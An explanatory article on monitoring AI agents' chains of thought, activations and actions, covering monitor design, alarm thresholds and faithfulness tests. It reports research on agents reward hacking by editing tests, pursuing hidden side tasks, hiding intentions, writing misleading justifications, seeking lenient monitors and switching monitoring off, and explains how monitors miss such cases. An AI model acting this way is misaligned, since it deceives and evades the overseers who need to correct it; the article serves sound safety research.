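# Inspecting AI reasoning in real time to detect unwanted behaviour early

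## What can be inspected while an AI system works

Real-time inspection of AI reasoning means watching an AI system while it works on a task, so that a person or a program can step in before unwanted behaviour does harm. These systems are mostly agents, which are language models that developers have connected to other software and that can browse the web, write and run code, and work through long tasks with little supervision. An agent may make mistakes, exceed its instructions or cheat. Agents produce far more text than people could read, so other programs do most of the watching. According to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models for this job during training, evaluation and deployment.

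Inspectors can examine three things, all produced by the same process: the text in which a system reasons, the numbers inside the network, and the actions the system takes.

### How a model produces reasoning and actions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it reads or writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. It does this in layers, each working on the output of the one before. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

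A reasoning model is a language model trained through reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought before it answers or acts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. The score normally depends on the result and not on the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that this is the main difference from the older technique of asking a chatbot to "think step by step". A chatbot's step-by-step answer has to be as polite and harmless as its other output. Training does not penalise a reasoning model for what appears in its chain of thought, and it favours whatever text there helps to reach a good result. The chain of thought can therefore contain a plan that would have lowered the model's score if it had appeared in the answer.

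An agent also acts by writing text. To edit a file or run a command, it writes a tool call, a short passage in a fixed format that names a tool and what to do with it. The surrounding software reads the tool call, carries it out, and returns the result to the agent as more tokens. Because the model can't carry out actions without this software, there is always a delay, however brief, between an agent proposing an action and the action happening.

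A monitor is a separate program that looks for unwanted behaviour in an AI system while it works. It is usually another language model, instructed on what to look for. The developer can let it read only the chain of thought, only the actions (tool calls and final answers), or both, which is called full context. Activations are not text, so they need a different kind of monitor, a small classifier called a probe.

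### One failing test

Suppose a billing program returns a total of 107.49 where one of its tests expects 107.50, and someone asks a coding agent to fix the failing test. The honest fix is to correct the rounding error. But the agent could change the expected value to 107.49 or delete the test, and the remaining tests would still pass. Scoring well in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. To study choices of roughly this kind, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, collected 173,561 coding sessions from a small open model.

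A monitor that reads only an agent's actions might receive a record of the agent opening two files, running the tests, editing the test file, running the tests again and reporting success. The edit is visible but isn't conclusive, because tests are sometimes wrong and changing one can be the right fix. The chain of thought may settle the question if it includes reasoning that a rounding bug is in a shared library, that fixing it there would take a while, and that updating the expected value is quicker. A monitor with the full context can also compare the chain of thought with the actions. For example, the chain of thought might describe the test as out of date when the actions show that the agent never opened the specification.

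Activations exist at every token the agent reads or writes, including the tokens of the request, so they are available before the agent has written anything. A probe turns them into a score for a behaviour such as "test tampering". The score does not include reasons, so anyone who wants to know why it is high has to go back to the text.

The action comes last, but it is less settled whether the activations reveal the choice before the chain of thought does. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov et al., 2026) tested this on a simpler choice, whether a model will call a tool at all. A probe read the activations just before the first token of reasoning. When it compared a case in which the model went on to call a tool with one in which it did not, it scored the tool-calling case higher more than 90% of the time. This suggests that the model decided before it started reasoning, but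 the signal weakened early in the reasoning before it recovered. The early and late readings agreed in more than 80% of cases, and in the rest the reasoning may have changed the outcome.

*Why2Speak* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for a reasoning model that had to decide whether to intervene. Before the reasoning began, a probe scored only 66% on the same measure, barely above the 63% of a text-only baseline. The decision became readable only near the end of the chain of thought. With reasoning switched off, it was readable almost perfectly from the start.

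Timing also seems to vary between model families. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained three small models on examples of reward hacking and tracked the signal through the chain of thought. In a Llama model it was strongest early and then faded, while in a Qwen model it built up towards the end. The coding agent's activations may therefore give an early hint, but somebody would have to measure how early for that particular model. Most of this evidence comes from models with four to nine billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

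### How good the evidence is

Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is misbehaving. OpenAI points out that a more capable monitor raises monitorability, while a system whose reasoning is harder to understand lowers it. Faithfulness is how closely the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Legibility is how easily a person can follow the written reasoning, whether or not it is faithful.

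A chain of thought can be fully legible and still be unfaithful, leaving out what actually caused the model's behaviour. In one case that Esakkiraja and colleagues describe, a user asks for a children's song, but the only available tool sets the volume. The model normally declined. When the researchers added the pattern associated with calling a tool to its activations, the model produced a fluent chain of thought that ended in setting the volume to 100. The text never mentioned the researchers' interference, which was the actual cause. A monitor can still work with partly faithful reasoning, as long as the incriminating part tends to appear.

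Two numbers describe how a monitor performs. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of bad cases that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose a coding agent tampers with tests in 10 sessions out of 1,000. A monitor that flags 9 of those 10 has a recall of 90%. If it also flags 10 of the 990 honest sessions, its false positive rate is only about 1%, but 10 of its 19 alarms are false. Tampering rates this low are plausible. Jiang and colleagues found shortcuts in 0.9% of 4,000 sessions when the instructions did not invite any, and had to use prompts that permitted cheating to collect enough examples.

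Recall also depends on what counts as a bad case. If the billing agent deletes the test but another test still fails, the agent has still cheated, even though the cheat didn't work. When Jiang and colleagues trained monitors on successful cheats only, most of them did worse than chance at ranking attempted cheats above honest work. The same kinds of monitor did well when the training labels marked every attempted cheat.

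### Three moments to step in

"Early" can mean while the model is generating its output, before the software carries out a proposed action, or after the session ends but before the consequences have spread. The timing determines which harms a monitor can still prevent.

During generation, the monitor reads a chain of thought or tool call that the agent has not finished writing. Stopping the agent at this point prevents everything that would follow. It is also the only chance to intervene when the text itself is harmful, such as dangerous instructions sent to a user word by word. But the evidence is incomplete. Jiang and colleagues replayed recorded sessions and cut the agent's last turn short at different points. With three quarters of the turn written, their best activation monitor ranked a cheating attempt above an honest one on the same problem about 95% of the time. With a quarter written,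 on problems where the agent could not edit the tests, the figure was 72%. Even the 95% result does not show that the alarm would come before the cheating, because the replays measured time to the end of the turn, not to the cheating itself.

A monitor can check an action before it happens, while the software holds the tool call. At that point, the evidence for the step is complete and the action has not yet had any effect. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes blocking actions before they cause harm as a core approach to oversight. Checking beforehand matters most for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database, making a payment or sending confidential data outside the company. However, it delays every action the monitor checks and can interrupt legitimate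 work. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) also mentions replacing the action with a safer one or reviewing it in more depth, and notes that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful where the agent can easily try again. Checking single actions can miss harm that builds up over many steps, each of which looks fine alone.

After the session ends, a monitor can read the whole record without delaying anyone. By then the payment has gone through, but much other harm is not yet final. The billing agent's altered test is probably still in a proposed change, and a reviewer who gets the alarm can reject it before the program reaches any customer. If the session was part of training, the developer can leave it out before the model learns from it. The check can also help people work out what went wrong, which UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder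 to monitor* (2026) counts as part of oversight, alongside tracking agents in use. A check after the session may be enough for ordinary test tampering, but it would be a poor choice for an agent that holds the company's passwords.

### The 2025 argument for reading chains of thought

Much of the interest in written reasoning began with a July 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues. Its roughly forty authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, as well as academics and outside safety researchers. They gave two reasons, which they called necessity and propensity, to expect a chain of thought to reveal something.

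The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, has to write out long chains of reasoning because of how it works. While it computes a single token, information moves only upwards through a fixed number of layers. A result from a high layer can return to a low layer for further work only if the model writes a token, which enters at the bottom on the next pass. Any long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to go through the text, much as a person doing long multiplication has to write down the intermediate sums. This is called the externalized reasoning property. For sufficiently difficult tasks, a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it says.

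The second half of that claim, unlike the first, does not rest on the architecture, which allows a model to use ordinary words with private meanings. The authors expected readable text because models first learn from large amounts of human writing and tend to keep its habits. They conceded that the incriminating part of the reasoning might stay in the activations while the visible part looked benign. They also left open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, but thought many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of its developer's control.

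Propensity is the tendency of models to write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. Researchers had found chains of thought with phrases such as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The authors considered propensity less robust than necessity, and admitted that nobody knew how much of the success of monitoring so far was due to each.

In the failing test, changing 107.50 to 107.49 takes no long calculation, and a capable model could do it without writing any reasoning about it. A monitor that catches this kind of cheating in the chain of thought is relying on the model's propensity to reason aloud even when it doesn't need to. A clean chain of thought is therefore weak evidence of honesty when the misbehaviour is easy, and Korbak and colleagues warned against taking a false sense of safety from it.

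"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" calls the opportunity fragile because it depended on how developers trained models at the time. More reinforcement learning that rewards only results could let the reasoning text drift away from readable English, as had happened in earlier experiments. Training the chain of thought directly, to make it shorter or less offensive, could make it less faithful. Even training that scores only the final answer could have some of this effect, since the same weights produce both the answer and the reasoning. New architectures might do their long reasoning in activations instead of text. A model might also learn to recognise that it is being observed. The paper recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results in the system cards for new models, and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy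 a model.

OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites this as evidence of a wider decline.

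## Reading the written reasoning with a second model

Monitoring a chain of thought typically means having one frontier AI agent review the reasoning and actions of another, as UK AISI wrote in December 2026. The monitor needs no special training, so a first version is quick to build, but small choices in the set-up change how much it catches.

### What the monitor reads and looks for

The monitor needs to see the task the user set, because it can't tell whether an action is out of place without knowing what the agent was supposed to do. The transcript follows, with the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. *Early work on monitorability evaluations*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, puts the monitor's instructions before the transcript and repeats them after it, presumably so that they appear close to where the monitor writes its verdict.

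A developer can read its own models' raw chains of thought, but a customer running a monitor may get only a summary, which can easily omit the one sentence that reveals unwanted behaviour. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) tested seven reasoning models and received only summarised reasoning from three, all in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family.

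The monitor reads a transcript written by the agent under suspicion. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that AI systems involved in recent incidents, such as hacking other companies, left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and in logs. Rein still advises developers to treat transcripts as untrusted input and to protect the systems that record and display them. In practice, this means instructing the monitor to judge the transcript and never obey anything in it, and taking the record from the surrounding software rather than from a file the agent can edit.

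The instructions must then define misbehaviour. METR's monitor looks for an agent pursuing a task that nobody gave it. Its instructions list examples, such as writing a backdoor (a hidden way into a program) or disguising unrelated work as part of the assignment. They exclude refusing the task and any hacking that the task requires. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) used a narrower rule for some of its tests. The agent could discuss a wide range of topics and call tools, and the monitor was to become suspicious only if the agent shared sensitive information externally or used it for some other malicious purpose. For the billing agent from the earlier example, the instructions might allow changes to any source file but forbid changes to a test unless the specification shows that the test is wrong.

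The developer also chooses the form of the verdict. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) compares a plain yes or no with a longer answer that names the type of misbehaviour, rates its severity and quotes the evidence. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) requires the quote to match the transcript exactly. An exact match lets a simple program confirm that the passage exists and lets a human reviewer go straight to it.

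### From a score to an alarm

METR asks its monitor for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the agent was pursuing something other than its task. These numbers don't behave like real probabilities, so METR sets the cut-off for an alarm by scoring innocent sessions, in which the agent did only its assigned task, and choosing the level that flags 5% of them. For one pairing of monitor and agent, the cut-off was 0.12, well below the 0.5 one might expect. METR then counts how many of the bad sessions score above the cut-off.

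Setting the cut-off accurately takes many innocent sessions. Even with 120 of them, only about six determine where it falls, and METR's widest error ranges spanned around 50 percentage points. Tied scores can also push the false positive rate above its target. In *A False Average*, Shiromani and Richter (2026) also aimed to flag 5% of honest sessions, but so many of these shared the same low score that the monitor flagged 26% of the honest sessions from one agent, GPT-5.4. For two other agents the figure was 8%. A developer who switches to a new agent therefore has to set the cut-off again and check the actual false positive rate.

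### Long transcripts and weak monitors

Agents can work for hours and produce transcripts too long for a monitor to read at once. When this happened, METR recorded a score of 0. This affected 23% of runs for the old GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7% for DeepSeek R1 and under 4% for the other monitors. Most of the failures involved transcripts that included reasoning, which made them longer. In a live system, a score of 0 would let the agent continue without its work having been read, so it would be safer to treat a failed reading as an alarm.

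One remedy is to split the transcript into pieces, attach the task and instructions to each, and use the highest score. But each extra piece makes a false alarm more likely. If an honest session has ten pieces, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The developer therefore has to set the threshold on whole sessions. Splitting can also separate a suspicious action from the reasoning that explains it.

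Another remedy is to summarise each interaction and then judge the combined summaries. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that this caught more misuse than reading the reasoning without summaries. The gain was larger with Claude 4 Sonnet as the monitor than with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, perhaps because a weaker model may leave the important detail out of its summary.

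A transcript that fits in the monitor's context window may still be too long for it to read well. In one METR run, an agent stopped halfway through a machine learning task to solve an unrelated puzzle about ornaments, and GPT-4o, acting as the monitor, gave the session a score of 0. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) varied session length from 2 to 64 turns and found that two of seven monitors were near-perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones. Their results on short sessions did not predict this drop, so a developer has to test a monitor on sessions as long as the real ones.

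How capable a monitor needs to be seems to depend on how capable the agent is. METR compared models by time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do the tasks that a model completes about half the time. Monitors with longer time horizons caught more unwanted behaviour, and agents with longer time horizons evaded detection more often. When the monitor couldn't see the agent's reasoning, the ratio between the two time horizons seemed to predict how often the agent would succeed. A monitor that is good enough for one agent may therefore be too weak for a more capable successor.

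More capable models also failed in different ways. GPT-4 Turbo overlooked an agent that downloaded and ran a tool for finding security holes. GPT-4o noticed the same tool in another run but concluded it could be part of the assignment. GPT-5 caught nearly all the obvious cases but was sometimes too lenient about odd behaviour. One agent had to slip a particular phrase into its notes without attracting attention. It did so, searched the file to check that the phrase was there, and added it again. GPT-5, which could not see the agent's reasoning, scored this at 0.03 and called the notes harmless record-keeping.

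A capable model can still be useless as a monitor if it refuses to evaluate the reasoning. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tried to use Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to grade reasoning about harmful requests. Both models refused to score most of it, even when told that the work was for safety research.

### Checking verdicts against known cases

To measure recall, a developer needs sessions in which it already knows what the agent did. METR creates them by giving the agent a main task and a secret side task, such as installing a program with a known security flaw. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants opportunities to cheat, such as a hidden copy of the solution, in a set of coding tasks and records whether the agent uses them. This gives reliable labels for the planted cheats without anyone telling the agent to cheat, but an agent that finds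 another shortcut will look honest in the records.

People can also label a sample by hand. Howe and Carroll had a model rate reasoning on a five-point scale, and one of them rated 50 of the same examples. The two ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. The researchers had earlier tried a much smaller model and disagreed with a large share of its verdicts.

When testing a monitor, the choice of known cases can matter as much as the choice of monitor. Duzan and Stickland gave models ordinary tasks, such as choosing a flight, and added an irrelevant detail that pushed them towards a particular answer. In one version, the prompt told the model to act on the detail and conceal that it had done so. A monitor based on GPT-5 detected 60–94% of the changed answers, because the models tended to mention the instruction in their reasoning. In the other version, the detail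 was only a passing remark, such as criticism of an airline's labour practices. It still changed answers, but detection was 41–46 percentage points lower in two of the four types of task, 11 points lower in a third and about the same in the fourth.

This happened even though the monitor had been given the exact detail to look for. Tests that instruct the agent to hide something may therefore overstate a monitor's ability. Well-meant instructions can also reduce detection. When Duzan and Stickland told models to concentrate on practical factors, the remark still influenced their choices, but detection in the everyday-choice tasks fell from 16% to 5%.

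### How much the reasoning adds

In March 2025, OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, an early demonstration that reading the reasoning helps. Baker and colleagues found that reward hacking was easier to catch with monitors that read the chain of thought than with monitors that saw only the actions. They also found that training a model against a chain-of-thought monitor taught it to hide its intentions. The models they studied are now several generations old.

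In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with newer models. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to look for ways to pass the automatic checks on coding and system administration tasks without doing the work properly. This produced 3,632 successful hacks. A GPT-5.4 monitor then scored each hack with the reasoning included and again with only the actions and their results. It ranked a hack above an honest session 97% of the time with the reasoning and 92% without it. The gap was wider at a cut-off that flagged 5% of honest sessions, where the monitor caught 82% of hacks with the reasoning and 44% without it.

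The 82% figure probably overstates the monitor's performance. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) points out that the agents' reasoning still referred to the instruction to hack, a clue that an agent cheating on its own initiative wouldn't provide. Bercovich and colleagues also tested a version without explicit mentions of hacking, and recall was 62%. This test may be too strict, since some agents write openly about cheating even when nobody has asked them to cheat. The real benefit of the reasoning probably lies between the two figures.

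METR's January 2026 study measured how often monitors noticed an agent doing a secret side task, using six main tasks and nine side tasks. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5's raw reasoning.

| Agent | Catch rate without reasoning | Catch rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Three models told to hack (Bercovich and colleagues) | 44% | 82% |
| GPT-5 with a secret side task (METR) | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a secret side task (METR) | 72% | 78% |

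METR found that giving its monitors access to the reasoning raised the catch rate by 28 percentage points for GPT-5 and 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had first reported a gain of more than 50 points for GPT-5, but corrected its figures in July 2026. METR offers two explanations for the difference between the models. Its monitors saw GPT-5's full reasoning but only summaries of Claude's, and they already caught Claude often from its actions, which left less to gain. METR also warns against comparing the two models directly, because the figures come from different sets of runs.

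The agents in that study rarely made a serious attempt at concealment, and METR had not tried to elicit their best performance. It had also told them to do the side task, and Duzan and Stickland found that kind of case easier to detect. The 80% catch rate therefore doesn't show how often a monitor would catch a careful agent acting on its own.

If 10 agents tampered with the tests in 1,000 billing sessions, a monitor with the recall that Bercovich and colleagues measured would catch about 8 of them if it read their reasoning and 4 if it did not. In both cases it would also raise about 50 false alarms, which somebody would have to sort through.

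### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

Giving a monitor more text can also make its verdict worse. Howe and Carroll trained small models to make particular choices, such as taking a reward now over a larger one later, and then gave them written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the models increasingly ignored the principles and made excuses in their reasoning. One model wrote that it might not even need the larger reward in a year. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model reasons towards a conclusion its training already favoured, emphasising the reasons for it and downplaying the others.

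A small monitor then judged whether each answer followed the principles. In a growing number of cases, it correctly flagged the violation when given only the answer but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. This can happen even when the model hides nothing, because a chain of thought may faithfully record how the model reached its answer and still mislead a monitor that accepts a bad argument.

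A stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake in at most 2 of about 60 cases, although the excuse about not needing the reward was one of them. So the problem looks manageable if the monitor is good enough. However, Howe and Carroll say developers commonly use smaller models to save time and money. Having the small monitor refer doubtful cases to a larger one wouldn't help much, because it wouldn't flag the cases where the excuse has worked as doubtful. The experiment was artificial. It used a single model with eight billion parameters, and all its training examples conflicted with the later principles, which would be a strange way to train a commercial system.

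Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that ordinary training could have a similar effect. Suppose that completing a task earns 10 points, and that an agent that follows the safety rules completes it half the time, for an average of 5. An agent that breaks the rules always completes it, but a monitor catches it 30% of the time and deducts 10 points, for an average of 7. Training will favour breaking the rules. It can also favour reasoning that treats the rules as obstacles, even if the score never depends on the reasoning, because that reasoning leads to the higher-scoring action. The argument is theoretical, but it suggests that a developer could end up with persuasive excuses without directly rewarding them.

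Running the monitor a second time on the actions alone would catch some of these cases but raise more false alarms. It would not help when the actions look innocent. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026), a September report for Science News, described new research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. Shiromani and Richter had found this pattern a month earlier in hacks from the collection by Bercovich and colleagues. The actions revealed about 77% of the hacks. For the other 23%, the monitor depended on the reasoning, and it missed most of them when the reasoning gave an innocent-sounding account of the same actions. Averaging over all the hacks hid how badly the monitor did on this group.

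So far this weakness has appeared mostly where researchers produced it on purpose. When Shiromani and Richter told live agents to hack and to describe their work innocently, the monitor caught all 127 resulting hacks, 13 of them only narrowly. Nearly all the hacks were visible in the agents' actions anyway. Shiromani and Richter recommend that developers report recall separately for hacks that aren't visible in the actions, since a monitor needs the reasoning to catch those. An independent check of the work also helps, because it doesn't rely on the agent's account. For the billing agent, this could mean running a fresh copy of the original tests.

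### Asking the model to report itself

A different approach is to have the agent report its own misbehaviour as it happens. This could give a warning before the harm is done, without a second model having to read millions of tokens to find the problem. It is unclear whether agents would report themselves.

In October 2026, Golchin and Wetter published a test of four reasoning models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6. The models received maths and science problems with a misleading hint or a supposedly leaked answer, and requests for advice that included personal details about the user. Most of the cases came from OpenAI's evaluation suite for monitorability. Each model had tools for contacting an AI or human monitor, and had to describe the misbehaviour, rate its severity and quote the evidence. GPT-5 read every complete session and decided which warranted a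 report.

When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the warranted cases on average. Requiring at least one tool call raised the number of reports to about 87% of the number of warranted cases, and tying the model's evaluation to tool use raised it to 147%. Since the last figure is above 100%, the models were also reporting sessions in which the judge had found nothing wrong. An instruction to report more can thus overwhelm reviewers with reports without helping them find the ones that matter.

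The models' severity ratings were worse. Golchin and Wetter rated a case as high severity if the misbehaviour had materially shaped the model's reasoning, actions and answer, and the models never gave a case that rating. The judge rated 478 of the reported cases as medium or high, but the models described 474 of these as low, so a reviewer who read only the reports marked as serious would have missed nearly all of these cases.

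The models also tended to choose the AI monitor over the human one. When the researchers offered a junior, a senior and a lead human reviewer, the junior received the most reports and the lead almost none. Golchin and Wetter conclude that models seek out the most lenient monitor. The choice could also be innocent, since an employee who thought a problem was minor would probably not take it to the head of the department either. But in a version of the test where the models' first tool calls failed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro also switched monitoring off in 47% of runs when it could choose between one AI and one human monitor.

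Golchin and Wetter attribute the low reporting rate to unwillingness, because all four models are good at using tools. That doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that a model doesn't recognise that a hint influenced its answer, or doesn't think of using a hint as misbehaviour. Better instructions might help a model that doesn't know what to report, but not one that avoids scrutiny.

Training agents to report their own misbehaviour may work better than instructing them to. Golchin and Wetter cite work by Lee, Yueh-Han and Korbak, who trained agents to report their own scheming through a tool call. This reduced undetected scheming by more than comparable outside monitors did. *Spilling the Beans* trained models to admit hidden objectives. A self-report can only cover what the model can recognise about itself, and a developer would need cases found independently to learn what the reports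 leave out. For now, self-reports can provide extra warnings, but a session without one is no evidence that the agent behaved well.

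## Testing whether the written reasoning reflects what the model computed

A monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought relies on that text at least partly reflecting the computation behind the agent's actions. Researchers cannot check this directly, because they cannot yet read a large network's activations well enough to write out its real reasoning. Instead, they change the prompt or the reasoning itself and see what happens to the answer.

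The billing agent could produce readable but misleading reasoning in three ways. It may decide to edit the test before it writes anything, then write a justification, such as the test being out of date. It may write sensible remarks about code style while the network computes something unrelated, since every extra token gives it another pass of computation. Or its choice of words may carry information that later steps use but a human reader can't see.

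*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) separately tests several hypotheses about how a model's written reasoning could be unfaithful. Cutting or altering the reasoning shows whether the answer depends on it, and replacing it with filler shows whether the extra tokens help by themselves. Paraphrasing the reasoning removes anything that depends on its exact wording. Planting a cue in the prompt, a method from other researchers, can expose a justification written after the model had reached its answer. Passing one of these tests makes one kind of failure less likely, but it doesn't prove that the reasoning is faithful.

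### Planting a cue

The cue test dates from 2023, when Turpin and colleagues published *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models sets of similar prompts, some with a feature that pushed towards a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. The feature changed the answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention it. A commentary called *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this ruled out the simplest picture, in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer. The answers differed without a matching difference in the stated reasons, so the feature must have affected the answers other than through the written reasoning.

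In the usual version today, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, then asks again with a hint that points to a different option, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably caused the switch. Another language model then reads the reasoning and judges whether it mentions the hint.

Suppose a researcher does this with 100 questions and the hint changes 40 answers. If 10 of those 40 chains of thought mention the hint, the score is 25%. The other 60 questions don't count because the hint didn't change their answers.

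A reader would have learned about the hint in ten of the 40 cases (25%), so the text isn't a complete record of what influenced the answer. A chain of thought that leaves out the hint may still describe every other step correctly. The result also doesn't imply that a monitor would catch a quarter of an agent's misbehaviour, because following a hint takes almost no reasoning, while sabotaging a project may take a lot. With only 40 cases, the true rate of mentioning the hint could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 40%.

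The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), which tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space wasn't the reason. In another experiment, reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often, but the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

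Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted them better than its size did. A simple keyword count found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. Young takes the gap as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning.

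The score also depends on how the mentions are judged. Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that encouraged the model to agree with someone's opinion, some of the classifiers agreed with each other barely more often than they would by chance.

Chance can also distort the count of changed answers. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes running Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on the same science questions without hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. A test whose hints point to the correct answer could attribute those 16 changes to the hint and penalise the model for not mentioning it. If chance explained 8 of the 40 changed answers in the example, and none of those 8 mentioned the hint, the corrected rate would be 10 out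 of 32, or 31%. Evaluators can correct for chance by asking each question many times, with and without the hint, and comparing how often the model gives the hinted answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, arguing that the test confuses omission with error. Any short account of a huge computation has to omit most of it. To separate the two, they generated many chains of thought for each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, one small model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time. Two other models stayed below 50%, and when the hint was in the formatting or metadata, extra attempts hardly raised the rate.

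A low rate per attempt can produce the 90% figure over 16 attempts. If each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of the 16 would mention it about 89% of the time. In a live system, the agent reasons once and then acts, so the rate for a single chain of thought matters more for monitoring.

### Cutting or altering the reasoning

A cue test covers only one influence, which the researcher already knows about. It doesn't show whether the model's answer depends on its written reasoning. To test that, Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning before the model answered. They used a 175-billion-parameter chatbot and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and collected 100 chains of thought per question, most of them three to six sentences long.

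In a first test, researchers stopped the model after each sentence of its reasoning and asked for its final answer. If the answer after one sentence matches the answer after all of them, the model had probably reached its conclusion before writing the rest. The full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model already scored 96% on the easiest of these science sets without any reasoning, so it had little need for the reasoning there.

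Next, the researchers planted mistakes in the chatbot's written reasoning. One problem said that 30% of people own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The chatbot had correctly worked out that 7.2% of people own at least four. Another model then changed the 24% in the reasoning to 20%. The chatbot continued from there, arrived at 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, so it had evidently used the written reasoning. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the reasoning or noticed the mistake.

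They also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain of thought for the question. The model's accuracy should have risen if the extra tokens helped by themselves, but it didn't. This was reassuring in 2023, but the chatbot they tested was not a reasoning model. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) cites newer research to support the possibility that a model can reason about one thing while writing about another.

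Model size also mattered. On seven of the eight sets of questions, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of one with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues suggested choosing a less capable model where faithful reasoning is important, but that is rarely practical for an agent, which has to be good enough to do the job. The result also means that a developer who upgrades an agent's model can lose the ability to follow its reasoning on a task, because the new model may not need to write out steps that the old one did.

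These tests can give different results from the cue test. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that didn't mention a hint and trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time. For one small Llama model, at least half of the chains of thought they could evaluate contained a step whose removal changed the answer. So a chain of thought can leave out the hint and still contain reasoning that the model relies on.

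### Rewording the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues tested whether the exact wording of a chain of thought carries hidden information that helps the chatbot answer. They had another model paraphrase the beginning of each chain without seeing the question, so it couldn't add its own solution. They didn't paraphrase the ending because it usually states the answer outright. The chatbot then continued from the paraphrased text and gave an answer. Accuracy should have dropped if the wording mattered, but it stayed about the same on almost every set of questions.

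If paraphrasing a model's reasoning doesn't lower its accuracy, either the reasoning contained no hidden code or the code survived the paraphrase. A model could, for instance, carry information in the order of its points, which a paraphrase may well preserve. A drop in accuracy would be ambiguous too, because unfamiliar wording can cause a model to make mistakes even when its reasoning contains no hidden code.

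Looking for strange text is no more reliable. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that a hidden message can look entirely normal, while odd text may be a harmless by-product of training. OpenAI's o3 model has produced strange word choices in its reasoning, and it is unclear whether they carry a hidden message or are such a by-product.

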